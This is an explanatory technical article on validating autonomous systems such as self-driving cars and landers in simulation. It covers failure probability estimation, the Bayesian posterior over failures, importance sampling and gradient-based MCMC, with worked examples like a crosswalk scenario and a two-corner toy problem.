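# Validating autonomous systems by probabilistic inference over their failures

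## What safety validation asks, and why counting failures is slow

Safety validation means checking that a system works correctly and safely in the environment where it will operate. For aircraft autopilots, collision-avoidance systems and self-driving vehicles, engineers do much of this checking in simulation, since road and flight tests are expensive, sometimes dangerous, and too few to show rare accidents. They run the system, vary the things it cannot control, such as gusts, sensor errors and other drivers, and look for crashes. They want to know how the system fails, how likely each kind of failure is, and how likely it is to fail at all.

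One family of methods treats these as questions of Bayesian inference. The prior is a probability model of what the environment may do, the evidence is the event that the system failed, and the posterior is a distribution over the ways it fails. A simpler alternative is to run the simulator many times and count the failures. This works well when the system fails often, but when failures are rare it takes more runs than most teams can carry out.

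Neither approach proves that a system is safe. Formal verification tries to do this by starting from a mathematical description of the system and showing that no disturbance can make it fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that need no such description and only feed inputs to the system and observe the result. (In a cyber-physical system, software and machinery interact over time.) According to Corso and colleagues, verification can handle small neural networks but generally not those with millions of parameters, so testing is often the only feasible option for large systems.

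### A car at a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) built a test case small enough to describe completely, and later studies have reused variants of it. An autonomous car drives at 25 miles per hour along an empty two-lane road towards a crosswalk, where a pedestrian is crossing at walking pace. The car's sensors measure the pedestrian's position and velocity with some error, a filter smooths the measurements, and a driving algorithm sets the car's acceleration. The algorithm is the *system under test*, the term for whichever controller, vehicle or model's safety is in question. It is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for keeping a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead, modified to treat the closest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. A pedestrian crossing the road barely moves along it, so the algorithm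 responds as it would to a nearly stationary vehicle and stops the car.

A *disturbance* is an input that the system under test does not control. The crosswalk scenario has six at every time step: two components of the pedestrian's acceleration, two errors in the measured velocity and two errors in the measured position. Koren and colleagues found that a run needs about 100 time steps to cover the scenario. At that length, one disturbance sequence x is a list of 600 numbers.

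The *disturbance model* p(x) is the probability distribution over such sequences, and it should match how often each would occur in operation. Koren and colleagues gave each of the 600 numbers a normal distribution with mean zero, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the sensors are right. The variance is 0.1 for sensor noise and longitudinal acceleration and 0.01 for lateral acceleration. They present this as a simplification, since a real pedestrian's movements also depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

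Every failure probability depends on a choice of this kind, and researchers make it differently. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a Gaussian process for their version of the crosswalk, which makes disturbances at neighbouring time steps similar. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated the largest sensor error that a safety requirement would allow, rather than measuring the sensor's noise. The standard deviation of this error along the road was 1 metre plus 2 centimetres for each metre of distance to the other vehicle. A sensor that meets the requirement should then do at least as well as the simulated one, assuming that smaller errors never make the planner worse,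 which is plausible for position noise.

Running the simulator on a disturbance sequence x produces a *trajectory* s = f(x), the sequence of states giving the position and speed of the car and the pedestrian at each step. All the randomness is in x, so the same x always produces the same trajectory. A *failure* is a trajectory that violates the safety requirement, here one in which the car hits the pedestrian.

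*Robustness* measures how far a trajectory stayed from failure, with failure at or below a set threshold. For collisions, it is usually the closest distance between the two parties during the run. For requirements with several conditions, engineers can write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and compute a robustness value from the formula. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, robustness distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful crossing, so a search method can use it to guide its search toward failures.

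A *failure mode* is a separate region of disturbance sequences that lead to failure in a similar way. The driving rule at the crosswalk ignores anyone who is not yet in the road, so one failure mode is a collision with a pedestrian who moves quickly off the kerb. Another could be a collision caused by sensor errors that misplace a steadily walking pedestrian. The clearest example is a pole that a controller has to balance upright. It can fall to the left or to the right, and very different pushes cause the two falls.

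### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues separate three things a tester may want. *Falsification* is the search for any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the failing sequence with the highest density under the disturbance model:

maximise p(x), subject to f(x) being a failure.

This is the aim of adaptive stress testing, an adversarial search that often uses reinforcement learning. *Failure probability estimation* is the computation of

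p = P(f(x) is a failure), with x drawn from the disturbance model,

where p without an argument stands for the failure probability.

A falsifier gives an engineer a specific crash to replay and fix, but that crash is weak evidence about the system's overall safety. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) point out that in a setting like city driving, it is trivial to show that failures exist. For example, a car can hit a pedestrian who sprints into its path. Searching for the most likely failure removes the absurd scenarios, but the probability density of one crash doesn't determine whether crashes happen once in a thousand crossings or once in a billion, because that depends on how many other sequences also fail. Acceptance and certification depend on this frequency, as does any comparison between two controllers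 that both crash occasionally.

The current systematic treatment of these topics is *Algorithms for Validation*, a 442-page textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss that MIT Press is scheduled to publish around 10 November 2026. It goes well beyond the three tasks. Penguin Random House's description lists falsification and failure probability estimation first, then formal methods for determining which states a system can reach, and then explainability and monitoring during operation. The field is small, and Kochenderfer, of Stanford, also co-wrote the 2021 survey and the crosswalk and truck studies.

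### The price of one more failure

*Plain Monte Carlo* is the most direct way to estimate p. It draws N disturbance sequences independently from the disturbance model, simulates each one, and divides the number of failures by N.

Each run is then a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/N. For a rare event the error only means something in proportion to p: being off by 0.0001 is harmless when p is 0.1 and ruinous when p is 0.00001. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error,

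√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN)).

When failures are rare, 1 − p is almost 1 and the expression is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends only on that number, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁵, 100 failures require 10⁷ runs.

As a general rule, estimating a failure probability p to within 10% relative error takes 100/p runs. *Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (2023) likewise gives 10⁵ runs for that precision when p is near 10⁻³, and *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the same 1/p growth for network faults. Sinha and colleagues stress that improving the system makes the measurement harder, since halving the failure rate doubles the number of runs needed.

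The formula doesn't include the number of disturbances or the length of a run, so a problem with 600 dimensions needs no more samples than one with two. The estimate is also unbiased, and a team can split the runs across as many machines as it has. Methods that try to improve on plain Monte Carlo may lose some of these properties.

| Case | Failure probability | Runs per expected failure | Runs for 10% error |
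|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 | 1.7 million |
| Simulated lunar lander | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 million | 180 million |
| A system that fails once in a billion runs | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 100 billion |

The crosswalk figure comes from Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, which uses a version of the problem with five disturbances per step instead of six. They ran the simulator 10⁷ times, which at this failure rate means around 590 collisions and a relative error of about 4%. They also ran ten trials of 50,000 runs each, with about three collisions expected per trial, and the plain Monte Carlo estimate missed the reference value by 28% on average. On a pole-balancing problem where a trial of that size should contain about one failure, the average error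 was 81%.

The lander in the table has a rarer failure, and measuring it well takes a lot of computation. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) collected a reference set of touchdowns outside the landing pad by plain Monte Carlo. This took 2 × 10⁹ runs, or about 520 days on a single processor core. That many runs gives roughly 1,100 failures and a 3% error. Even a 10% error would have taken some 46 days.

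The lander simulation is fast, taking around 22 milliseconds a run. Warner and colleagues used a commercial truck simulator coupled to the real planning software, and 2,000 runs took 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 10⁷ runs would take 15 years. Parallel machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the total computing.

### When no run fails

The commercial planner had no collisions in those 2,000 truck runs, in which another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, while the plain Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of its runs. Counting therefore estimates the commercial planner's failure probability as exactly zero, and putting that zero into the variance formula gives an absurd error estimate of zero.

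An upper bound is more informative. If the true failure probability is p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Find the p for which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If N runs produce no failure, the failure probability p is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, because any larger p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is called the *rule of three*. For the truck, 2,000 runs without a collision give a bound of 3/2,000, or one collision in about 670 cut-ins. So 26 hours of collision-free simulation cannot distinguish a planner that crashes once in a thousand cut-ins from one that crashes once in a billion. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 collision-free runs, or more than five months at the same speed.

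Corso and colleagues describe two other ways to get such a bound. One is Bayesian and represents the tester's belief about p with a Beta distribution. If that belief starts out uniform, the 95% limit after N clean runs is again about 3/N. The other uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound on how far an average can stray from its mean. This limit is much weaker because the inequality doesn't use the small variance of rare events. It would take about 820,000 clean runs to reach the limit that the rule of three gives after 2,000.

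The rule only covers independent draws from the disturbance model. A search that steers its inputs towards a crash and finds none may well be stronger evidence of safety than the same number of random runs, but the rule can't be used to quantify that evidence. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the survey lists as an open question how sure one can be of a system when no failure has been found, and calls for search algorithms with formal or probabilistic guarantees.

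### The two-corner example

It helps to have a problem with a known answer. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues adapted one from Sinha and colleagues that fits on a sheet of paper. The disturbance consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are independent standard normal variables. The system fails when |x₁| and x₂ are both at least 3. The failures fill two corners of the plane, one at the upper right and one at the upper left, and each corner is a failure mode. Robustness is

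r(x) = 3 − min(|x₁|, x₂),

with failure at r ≤ 0. The origin has robustness 3. The point (2, 2.5) has robustness 1, and (−3.2, 3.1) has robustness −0.1, a failure in the left corner.

A standard normal variable is at least 3 with probability 0.00135. That is the chance that x₂ is large enough. The chance for |x₁| is twice as high, because x₁ may be large in either direction. The two are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

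p = 2 × 0.00135² = 3.64 × 10⁻⁶.

This is one failure in about 274,000 draws, and plain Monte Carlo needs some 27 million draws for 10% error. For two random numbers that is a moment's work. At the truck simulator's 47 seconds a run it would be 41 years. (The table of Monte Carlo results in Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues has 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for this problem, apparently a slip in the exponent: by their own definition 10⁷ draws should contain about 36 failures, and the printed value would mean 350.)

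The three tasks have different solutions here. Any point in either corner, such as (5, 4), is enough for falsification. The most likely failure is a tie between (3, 3) and (−3, 3), where the density is about 8,100 times lower than at the origin. A search that returns (3, 3) completes the second task but misses the other corner, which contains half of the failure probability.

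## Failure as evidence: the posterior over disturbances

To describe the failures of the two-corner example completely, one has to give both corners and the share of the failure probability in each. Bayes' rule produces a distribution with this information. Suppose an engineer knows only that a run ended in failure and wants to work out which disturbances were behind it. Then

p(x | failure) = P(failure | x) p(x) / P(failure).

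Since x fixes the trajectory, P(failure | x) is either 1 or 0. Write 1[x causes failure] for the function that equals 1 if x makes the system fail and 0 otherwise. The rule becomes

p(x | failure) = 1[x causes failure] p(x) / p, with p = ∫ 1[x causes failure] p(x) dx.

The disturbance model p(x) is the *prior*, the 0-or-1 function is the *likelihood*, and the failure distribution p(x | failure) is the *posterior*. Statisticians call the denominator the *evidence*, which is confusing here because in ordinary speech the evidence is the failure itself. The denominator is the average of the likelihood over the prior. Since the likelihood equals 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere, this average is the failure probability p.

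Conditioning on failure removes every safe sequence and multiplies the density of every failing one by 1/p. In the two-corner example, this factor is about 274,000. The density at (3, 3) rises from 0.00002 to 5.4, while the density at (2, 2.5), a near miss, drops to zero. The factor is the same for all failures, so their likelihoods relative to each other stay the same as in operation.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, applied this framing to systems that act step by step, including the crosswalk car and a lunar lander. Their reason was practical. Statisticians have already written good software for sampling from awkward posteriors, and an engineer can use it by wrapping an existing simulator in a probabilistic programming language, which treats the disturbances as random variables and conditions them on the outcome. (Their sampler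 needs gradients, so they smoothed the sharp edge between safe and failing runs.)

### What one counterexample leaves out

Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, often the most likely or most extreme one, which Delecki and colleagues identify as the main drawback of these methods. The failures they miss can matter far more than the one they find. Suppose the left corner in the two-corner example starts at x₁ = −3.2 instead of −3, and the right corner shrinks to a small square where both inputs lie between 3 and 3.05. The most likely failure is still (3, 3), but the square is so small that it contains only 4% of the failure probability. A team that found the most likely failure and fixed that mode would prevent only one crash in 23. About 96 of 100 draws from the posterior would land in the left corner.

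The most likely failure is the peak of the posterior, since p(x | failure) is proportional to p(x) wherever the system fails. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) use adaptive stress testing to find this peak and start their sampler there.

With many disturbances, though, the peak looks unlike an ordinary failure. Suppose a crosswalk collision happened only when one particular disturbance out of the 600 reached 3 standard deviations. In the most likely failure, that disturbance is exactly 3 and the other 599 are exactly zero, so nearly all the sensor readings are perfect and the pedestrian hardly wavers. In a typical failure, the other 599 have their usual size, and their squares, in units of the variance, add up to about 599. Even the smallest such sum among 10,000 posterior draws would be near 480. The most likely failure is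 useful for diagnosis because it leaves out everything irrelevant to the crash. Posterior draws look like the crashes a fleet would record, if the disturbance model is right.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) argues that estimating the failure probability accomplishes all three validation tasks, because it also produces a distribution of failures. Any draw from that distribution is a counterexample, and the draw with the highest p(x) serves as the most likely failure. This works well for the two-input problems in much of the paper. But with 600 inputs, the best draw is far from the peak of the distribution, and a direct search would get closer.

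Posterior draws also give averages. For any quantity h(x), such as impact speed,

E[h(x) | failure] = ∫ h(x) p(x | failure) dx,

and the mean of h over a set of posterior draws estimates it. Multiplying by p gives the expected severity per run, with safe runs counted as zero. In the two-corner example the average robustness of a failure is −0.15, so most failures only just cross the threshold. It makes less sense to average the disturbances themselves. Their mean is (0, 3.28), a point between the two corners at which the system is safe.

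A sample of failures can also show which inputs are responsible. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) note that the failure probability alone does not show why failures occur. They compute Shapley effects, which divide responsibility for the outcome among the inputs in shares that add up to one, even when the inputs are correlated. In the two-corner example, each input's share is almost exactly one half, since neither can cause a failure without the other. The researchers estimate the shares and their error bounds from one set of failures, with no further simulator runs. This is useful in aerospace and nuclear engineering, where a single run can take days of processor time.

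### The perfect proposal

The posterior also turns out to be the ideal distribution for estimating p. Importance sampling starts by multiplying and dividing by the density of a proposal q(x):

p = ∫ 1[x causes failure] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[x causes failure] (p(x) / q(x)) q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. So one can draw x₁, …, x_N from the proposal, run the simulator on each, and compute

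p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ causes failure] w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

A failure that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under the disturbance model gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is positive wherever a failure has positive density under the disturbance model.

For the two-corner example, a reasonable proposal is to toss a coin to choose (3, 3) or (−3, 3), then draw from a standard normal distribution centred there. One draw in four then fails, and reaching 10% relative error takes about 1,800 draws instead of 27 million. The gain can be larger for rarer failures. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, tested a learned proposal on a runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. With ten million draws, they estimated it as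 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is rough, but plain Monte Carlo would need about 2.5 trillion runs to expect a single failure.

How good can a proposal be? The variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = (1/N) (E_q[(1[x causes failure] w(x))²] − p²),

which depends on how much the product of indicator and weight varies from draw to draw. If the product were the same for every draw, the variance would be zero. Now let q be the failure distribution itself. Every draw fails, and every draw has the weight

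w(x) = p(x) / (p(x) / p) = p.

One draw from the optimal density q would give the exact answer, but computing its weight requires the value of q(x), and the formula for q(x) contains p, the probability being estimated. *BIMC* (2019), a method for rare-event estimation, describes the optimal density as the input density restricted to the event and renormalised, with p as the normalising constant. In practice, engineers choose a proposal they can evaluate and try to make it resemble the posterior.

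### Drawing failures without learning their probability

Drawing from the posterior doesn't require p at all. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler proposes a move from a failing sequence x to a candidate x′, and decides whether to accept it from the ratio

p(x′ | failure) / p(x | failure) = 1[x′ causes failure] p(x′) / p(x).

The unknown p cancels. So a team could collect a million correctly distributed failures and still have no idea how often the system fails.

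A small change to the two-corner example shows why. If we halve the disturbance model's density at every failing point and spread the leftover probability over the safe points, the failure probability halves, but the posterior and any sample from it stay exactly the same.

The engineer does know p(x), however, and rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p = p(x) / p(x | failure)

at any failing point x. At (3, 3) this is 0.0000196 / 5.39 = 3.64 × 10⁻⁶, the right answer. One could estimate the posterior density in the denominator by counting how many draws fall close to the point. This works in one or two dimensions. With 600, hardly any draw falls close to any given point. Lipkis and Agogino make a similar observation and instead connect the disturbance model to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions.

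Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, write that almost any estimator of the evidence relies on importance sampling, explicitly or not, even when it also uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. Importance sampling therefore links estimating the evidence to sampling from the posterior. Posterior draws show where a proposal should put its mass, and a good proposal produces failures that, after reweighting, approximate the posterior. But solving one problem doesn't automatically solve the other.

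### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

*Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) sets out the same correspondence between failure probability and evidence for structural reliability engineers, but notes that the failure distribution isn't a posterior in the sense of Bayesian inference, since no data enter the likelihood. This seems right, because nobody has observed a failure; the engineer supposes one and asks what would have led to it. The calculation takes the system and the disturbance model as known, so p is a fixed number, and its estimate is uncertain only because computing time is limited.

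The framing is valuable because of the methods it makes available. Uribe and colleagues, for example, used a technique from Bayesian inverse problems to find the few directions in a high-dimensional input space that matter for failure.

Two other calculations in safety validation are Bayesian in the usual sense, with data and a real unknown:

| What is unknown | Prior | Data | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
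| The disturbances in a failing run | The disturbance model p(x) | None: the failure is supposed | The failure distribution |
| The failure probability p | The tester's belief about p | The number of runs and failures | A distribution over values of p |
| The boundary between safe and failing inputs | A random function over the inputs | The outcome of each run | A distribution over possible boundaries |

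In the commercial truck planner example, if the tester's prior belief about p is a Beta(a, b) distribution, its density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The likelihood of k failures in N runs is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives a Beta(a + k, b + N − k) posterior. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the planner's 2,000 clean runs give Beta(1, 2001). Its mean is 1/2,002, or about one collision in 2,000 cut-ins, even though the tester has seen none.

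With so little data, the prior matters a lot. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1:

| Prior | Mean of p after 2,000 clean runs | 95% upper limit | Probability that p is below 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.00050 | 0.0015 | 2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.00025 | 0.00096 | 16% |

Both priors are meant to be neutral, but the probability that the planner meets a target of one collision in 100,000 cut-ins is eight times higher under one than under the other. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls for quantifying this kind of uncertainty for parts such as a car's perception system, because engineers usually have too little data to estimate the failure rates of reliable components accurately. A posterior over p, however, does not describe how the truck would crash.

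Moss and colleagues designed Bayesian Safety Validation to estimate the unknown failure boundary when a simulator is too slow to run many times. They fit a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to the runs made so far, and it assigns each untested input a probability of failure. For a deterministic system, this probability reflects only uncertainty about the untested input, because a single run would show whether it causes a failure. The disturbance model separately specifies how often that input occurs.

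The term "posterior failure probability" is easily confused with the posterior over disturbances. In structural engineering, it can mean the failure probability computed after measurements have updated the input distribution, as in *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026). An autonomous-driving team could do the same by using sensor logs to update p(x) before computing the failure probability p. The failure distribution would then be conditioned on both the logged data and the assumed failure.

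### Weighting runs by severity

The exact posterior needs a sharp line between safe and failing runs, and it gives no extra weight to a bad crash over a mild one. Some researchers therefore sample from a different target,

p(x) exp(J(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(x) exp(J(x)) dx,

where J(x) is a cost that rises with the severity of the outcome. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use this target to predict failures in systems such as drone swarms and power grids. They call it a pseudo-posterior. Its logarithm is, up to a constant, J(x) + log p(x), their "risk-adjusted cost", so a run can get a high density by being severe, by being likely, or by some mixture of the two.

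The exact posterior is the limiting case in which J is zero for failures and minus infinity for safe runs. With a finite J, safe runs keep some of the probability, and they can keep almost all of it. In the two-corner example, let J(x) = β min(|x₁|, x₂), so that the cost rises as robustness falls and β sets how strongly severity counts:

| Target | Share of draws that fail | Average robustness | Normalising constant |
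|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | 0.0004% | 3.2 | 1 |
| Severity-weighted, β = 1 | 0.008% | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Severity-weighted, β = 6 | 42% | 0.15 | 2,900 |
| Severity-weighted, β = 10 | 99.6% | −1.9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Exact posterior | 100% | −0.15 | 3.64 × 10⁻⁶ |

At β = 1, a perfect sampler would return a safe run more than 99.99% of the time. Raising β to 10 makes nearly every draw a failure, but the draws cluster around (5, 5) and (−5, 5), where the disturbance model's density is nine million times lower than at (3, 3). These failures are far more extreme than those that would occur in operation. The normalising constant Z doesn't help estimate p either, because it is the average of exp(J(x)) over all runs, including safe ones. Here Z is greater than one, so it can't be a probability.

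Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, worked out when this kind of weighting helps to find failures. Write J as βS, where S is a score. The weighting raises the share of failures exactly when the average of exp(βS) is higher among failing runs than among safe ones. If every failure also scores at least m higher than every safe run, the share of failures is at least

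1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) exp(−βm)),

which tends to one as β grows. For the p of the two-corner example, half the draws are sure to fail once βm reaches 12.5. A score based on robustness has no such gap, though, because a run that barely avoids failure scores almost the same as one that barely fails. Khandait and colleagues also prove that, of all distributions with at least a given average score, the weighted one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is thus a sensible target for someone who wants severe cases with as little other distortion as possible.

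The target exp(J) also depends on the units of J. Measuring the cost in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the exponent by 100 and changes the target completely. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a different likelihood. It finds situations in which a robot controller shows a behaviour that the user specifies, such as jerky motion. The likelihood is a normal curve around the desired value of the behaviour, and the user sets its width by choosing what share of ordinary situations should count as close to that value. If the user wants the behaviour to be as strong as possible, RoCUS first maps its values onto a scale from 0 to 1 and sets the desired value to 1. With a share of 10%, it concentrates on roughly the jerkiest tenth of runs, whether or not any of them is dangerous. The normalising constant measures how common such behaviour is, which again is not the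 failure probability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they use the terms prior, likelihood and posterior "quite liberally".

RoCUS is meant to find representative cases more than extreme ones. A car that will only drive in New York City is unlikely to meet a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, so its developers learn more from a milder swerve around a pedestrian. Many of the behaviours studied with RoCUS aren't failures. One experiment was a search for obstacle layouts that let a robot cross an arena in nearly a straight line. For a planner that searches a random tree of paths, these layouts had a clear diagonal corridor with obstacles on either side. For a controller that steers by a modified attraction to its goal, obstacles were also slightly more common at the two ends of the corridor because of how that controller moves around them.

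An engineer who wants severe failures and no safe cases can keep the indicator and sample from a target proportional to 1[x causes failure] p(x) exp(J(x)). The normalising constant is then the failure probability p times the average of exp(J(x)) among failures, so recovering p requires a separate estimate of that average.

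## Sampling failures with gradients from the simulator

The failure distribution is hard to sample because failures are rare, have many dimensions and may fall into separate modes. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki and colleagues give an existing sampling algorithm the simulator's derivatives, which show how a small change to each disturbance would move the system toward or away from failure.

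### Sampling by random walk

The algorithm is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces a chain of draws, each depending on the one before. The simplest version is the Metropolis algorithm. It needs a target density π(x), which for failures can be 1[x causes failure] p(x), since the constant p cancels. From the current point x, it repeats three steps:

1. Add a small random step to x to get a candidate x′.
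2. Run the simulator on x′ and compute the ratio π(x′)/π(x).
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, π(x′)/π(x)). Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

In the two-corner example, suppose the chain is at (3.2, 3.1). The candidate (3.5, 3.3) also fails and has 0.19 times the density of the current point, so the chain moves there with probability 19%. The candidate (2.9, 3.1) is safe, so the ratio is zero and the chain stays put.

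This rule keeps the draws in the right proportions. If x′ is one-fifth as likely as x, the chain accepts one in five proposed moves from x to x′ but every proposed move back. Once the draws follow the target distribution, equal numbers of moves go each way, so the distribution no longer changes.

The random walk slows down as the number of disturbances grows. If the disturbances are independent standard normals and we ignore the failure condition, a chain whose steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate accepts 76% of its candidates with two disturbances, but fewer than two in a billion with 600. The chain therefore has to take smaller steps. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, derives that the best step size in high dimensions is the one at which the chain accepts about 23% of its candidates. With 600 disturbances, that is a standard deviation of about 0.1.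 Progress is then slow because successive steps point in unrelated directions, so the distance covered after n steps grows only like √n.

### Following the gradient

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes the steps keep their direction. Neal compares it to a frictionless puck that slides over a surface whose height at x is −log π(x), so that likely points lie in the valleys. For each new draw, the algorithm gives the puck a random push v, with one standard normal number per disturbance, and lets it slide for a while. A computer has to simulate the slide in short steps of some size η. With g(x) for the gradient of log π(x), each step consists of three updates:

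v ← v + (η/2) g(x)

x ← x + η v

v ← v + (η/2) g(x)

On an exact path, the energy H(x, v) = −log π(x) + |v|²/2 would stay constant. The short steps introduce a small error, which the algorithm corrects with a Metropolis rule that accepts the end point (x′, v′) with probability min(1, exp(H(x, v) − H(x′, v′))). Because the error is small, the puck can travel a long way and still have a good chance of acceptance.

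Neal tested this on 100 independent normal variables with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. In the same computing time, the errors in the estimated means were about ten times smaller than with a random walk, except for the few narrowest variables. He also derived that the number of steps between nearly independent draws grows with the dimension d like d for the random walk and like d^(1/4) for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Going from 2 disturbances to 600 therefore multiplies the number of steps by 300 for the random walk and by about 4 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

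Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026), in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, recover the known result that as the dimension d grows, the variance of a random-walk proposal has to shrink like 1/d, while that of a standard one-step gradient proposal has to shrink only like 1/d^(1/3). They also construct gradient-based proposals with exponents arbitrarily close to zero. The derivation assumes independent variables with smooth densities, which a simulator full of crashes doesn't provide, but it is well established that gradients allow larger steps in high dimensions.

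A user of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has to choose the step size and the number of steps. With too few steps the method becomes a random walk again, and with too many the puck slides back to where it started. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) introduced a method that chooses the number of steps automatically. It extends the path by 1 step, then 2, then 4, each time forwards or backwards at random, until the path starts to double back on itself. This happens when the line from one end of the path to the other makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the puck's direction. The next draw comes from the points along the path. Running only forwards until the first U-turn would be simpler, but the procedure would no longer be reversible and could converge to the wrong distribution. The method also tunes the step size, so someone with no experience of MCMC can use it.

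### From simulator to sampler

Delecki and colleagues wrap the simulator in Turing, a probabilistic programming language with a ready-made implementation of this sampler.

To get the gradient, the sampler has to differentiate the outcome with respect to every disturbance. The simulator computes each state from the previous state and the current disturbance, and this calculation includes the controller's response. A gust at step t therefore acts on the final state through all the states in between. By the chain rule, its effect is a product of matrices of derivatives:

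∂s_T/∂x_t = (∂s_T/∂s_{T−1}) ⋯ (∂s_{t+2}/∂s_{t+1}) (∂s_{t+1}/∂x_t).

Automatic differentiation software generates code for the derivatives from the simulator's code. In reverse mode, it runs the trajectory forwards once and then works backwards from the outcome, which produces the derivatives for all disturbances together. Estimating them by changing one disturbance at a time would take 600 extra runs for the crosswalk scenario. Since the derivatives cover the whole run, the method also works for controllers with memory, such as one that acts on a filtered estimate of its position.

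### Smoothing the edge of failure

The 0-or-1 likelihood has no useful gradient. It is zero for every safe run, however close that run came to a crash. Delecki and colleagues replace it with a normal curve in Δ(x), the distance to failure, which is positive for safe runs and zero for every failing run. The new target is

log π(x) = log p(x) − Δ(x)²/(2ε) + constant,

where ε is the smoothing variance. A safe run now has a gradient with two parts. One pulls the disturbances towards failure and the other pulls them back towards values that are common in operation.

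They illustrate this with a single standard normal variable that counts as a failure beyond 5 in either direction. At x = 4 with ε = 0.01, the pull towards failure has strength 100 and the pull back has strength 4. The two balance at x = 5/(1 + ε), or 4.95, which is still just safe. So a perfect sampler for this target also returns some safe runs, and one can calculate how many. In one tail, the failing points have a total weight of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The safe points have a total weight of

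c exp(−25/(2(1 + ε))) Φ(5c), with c = √(ε/(1 + ε)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is 2.90 × 10⁻⁷ for ε = 0.01 and 3.27 × 10⁻⁶ for ε = 0.1.

| Smoothing variance ε | Share of draws that fail | Largest stable step | Push needed to reach the other tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.60 | 15 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.20 | 50 standard deviations |
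| 0.001 | 81% | 0.06 | 158 standard deviations |

A smaller ε wastes fewer draws but makes the surface steeper. Neal shows that the simulated slide becomes unstable when the step exceeds twice the width of the narrowest valley. On the safe side of the edge, that width is c. If ε is divided by ten, the steps must be about a third as long, so each path takes about three times as many simulator runs. Delecki and colleagues found that values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1 worked well.

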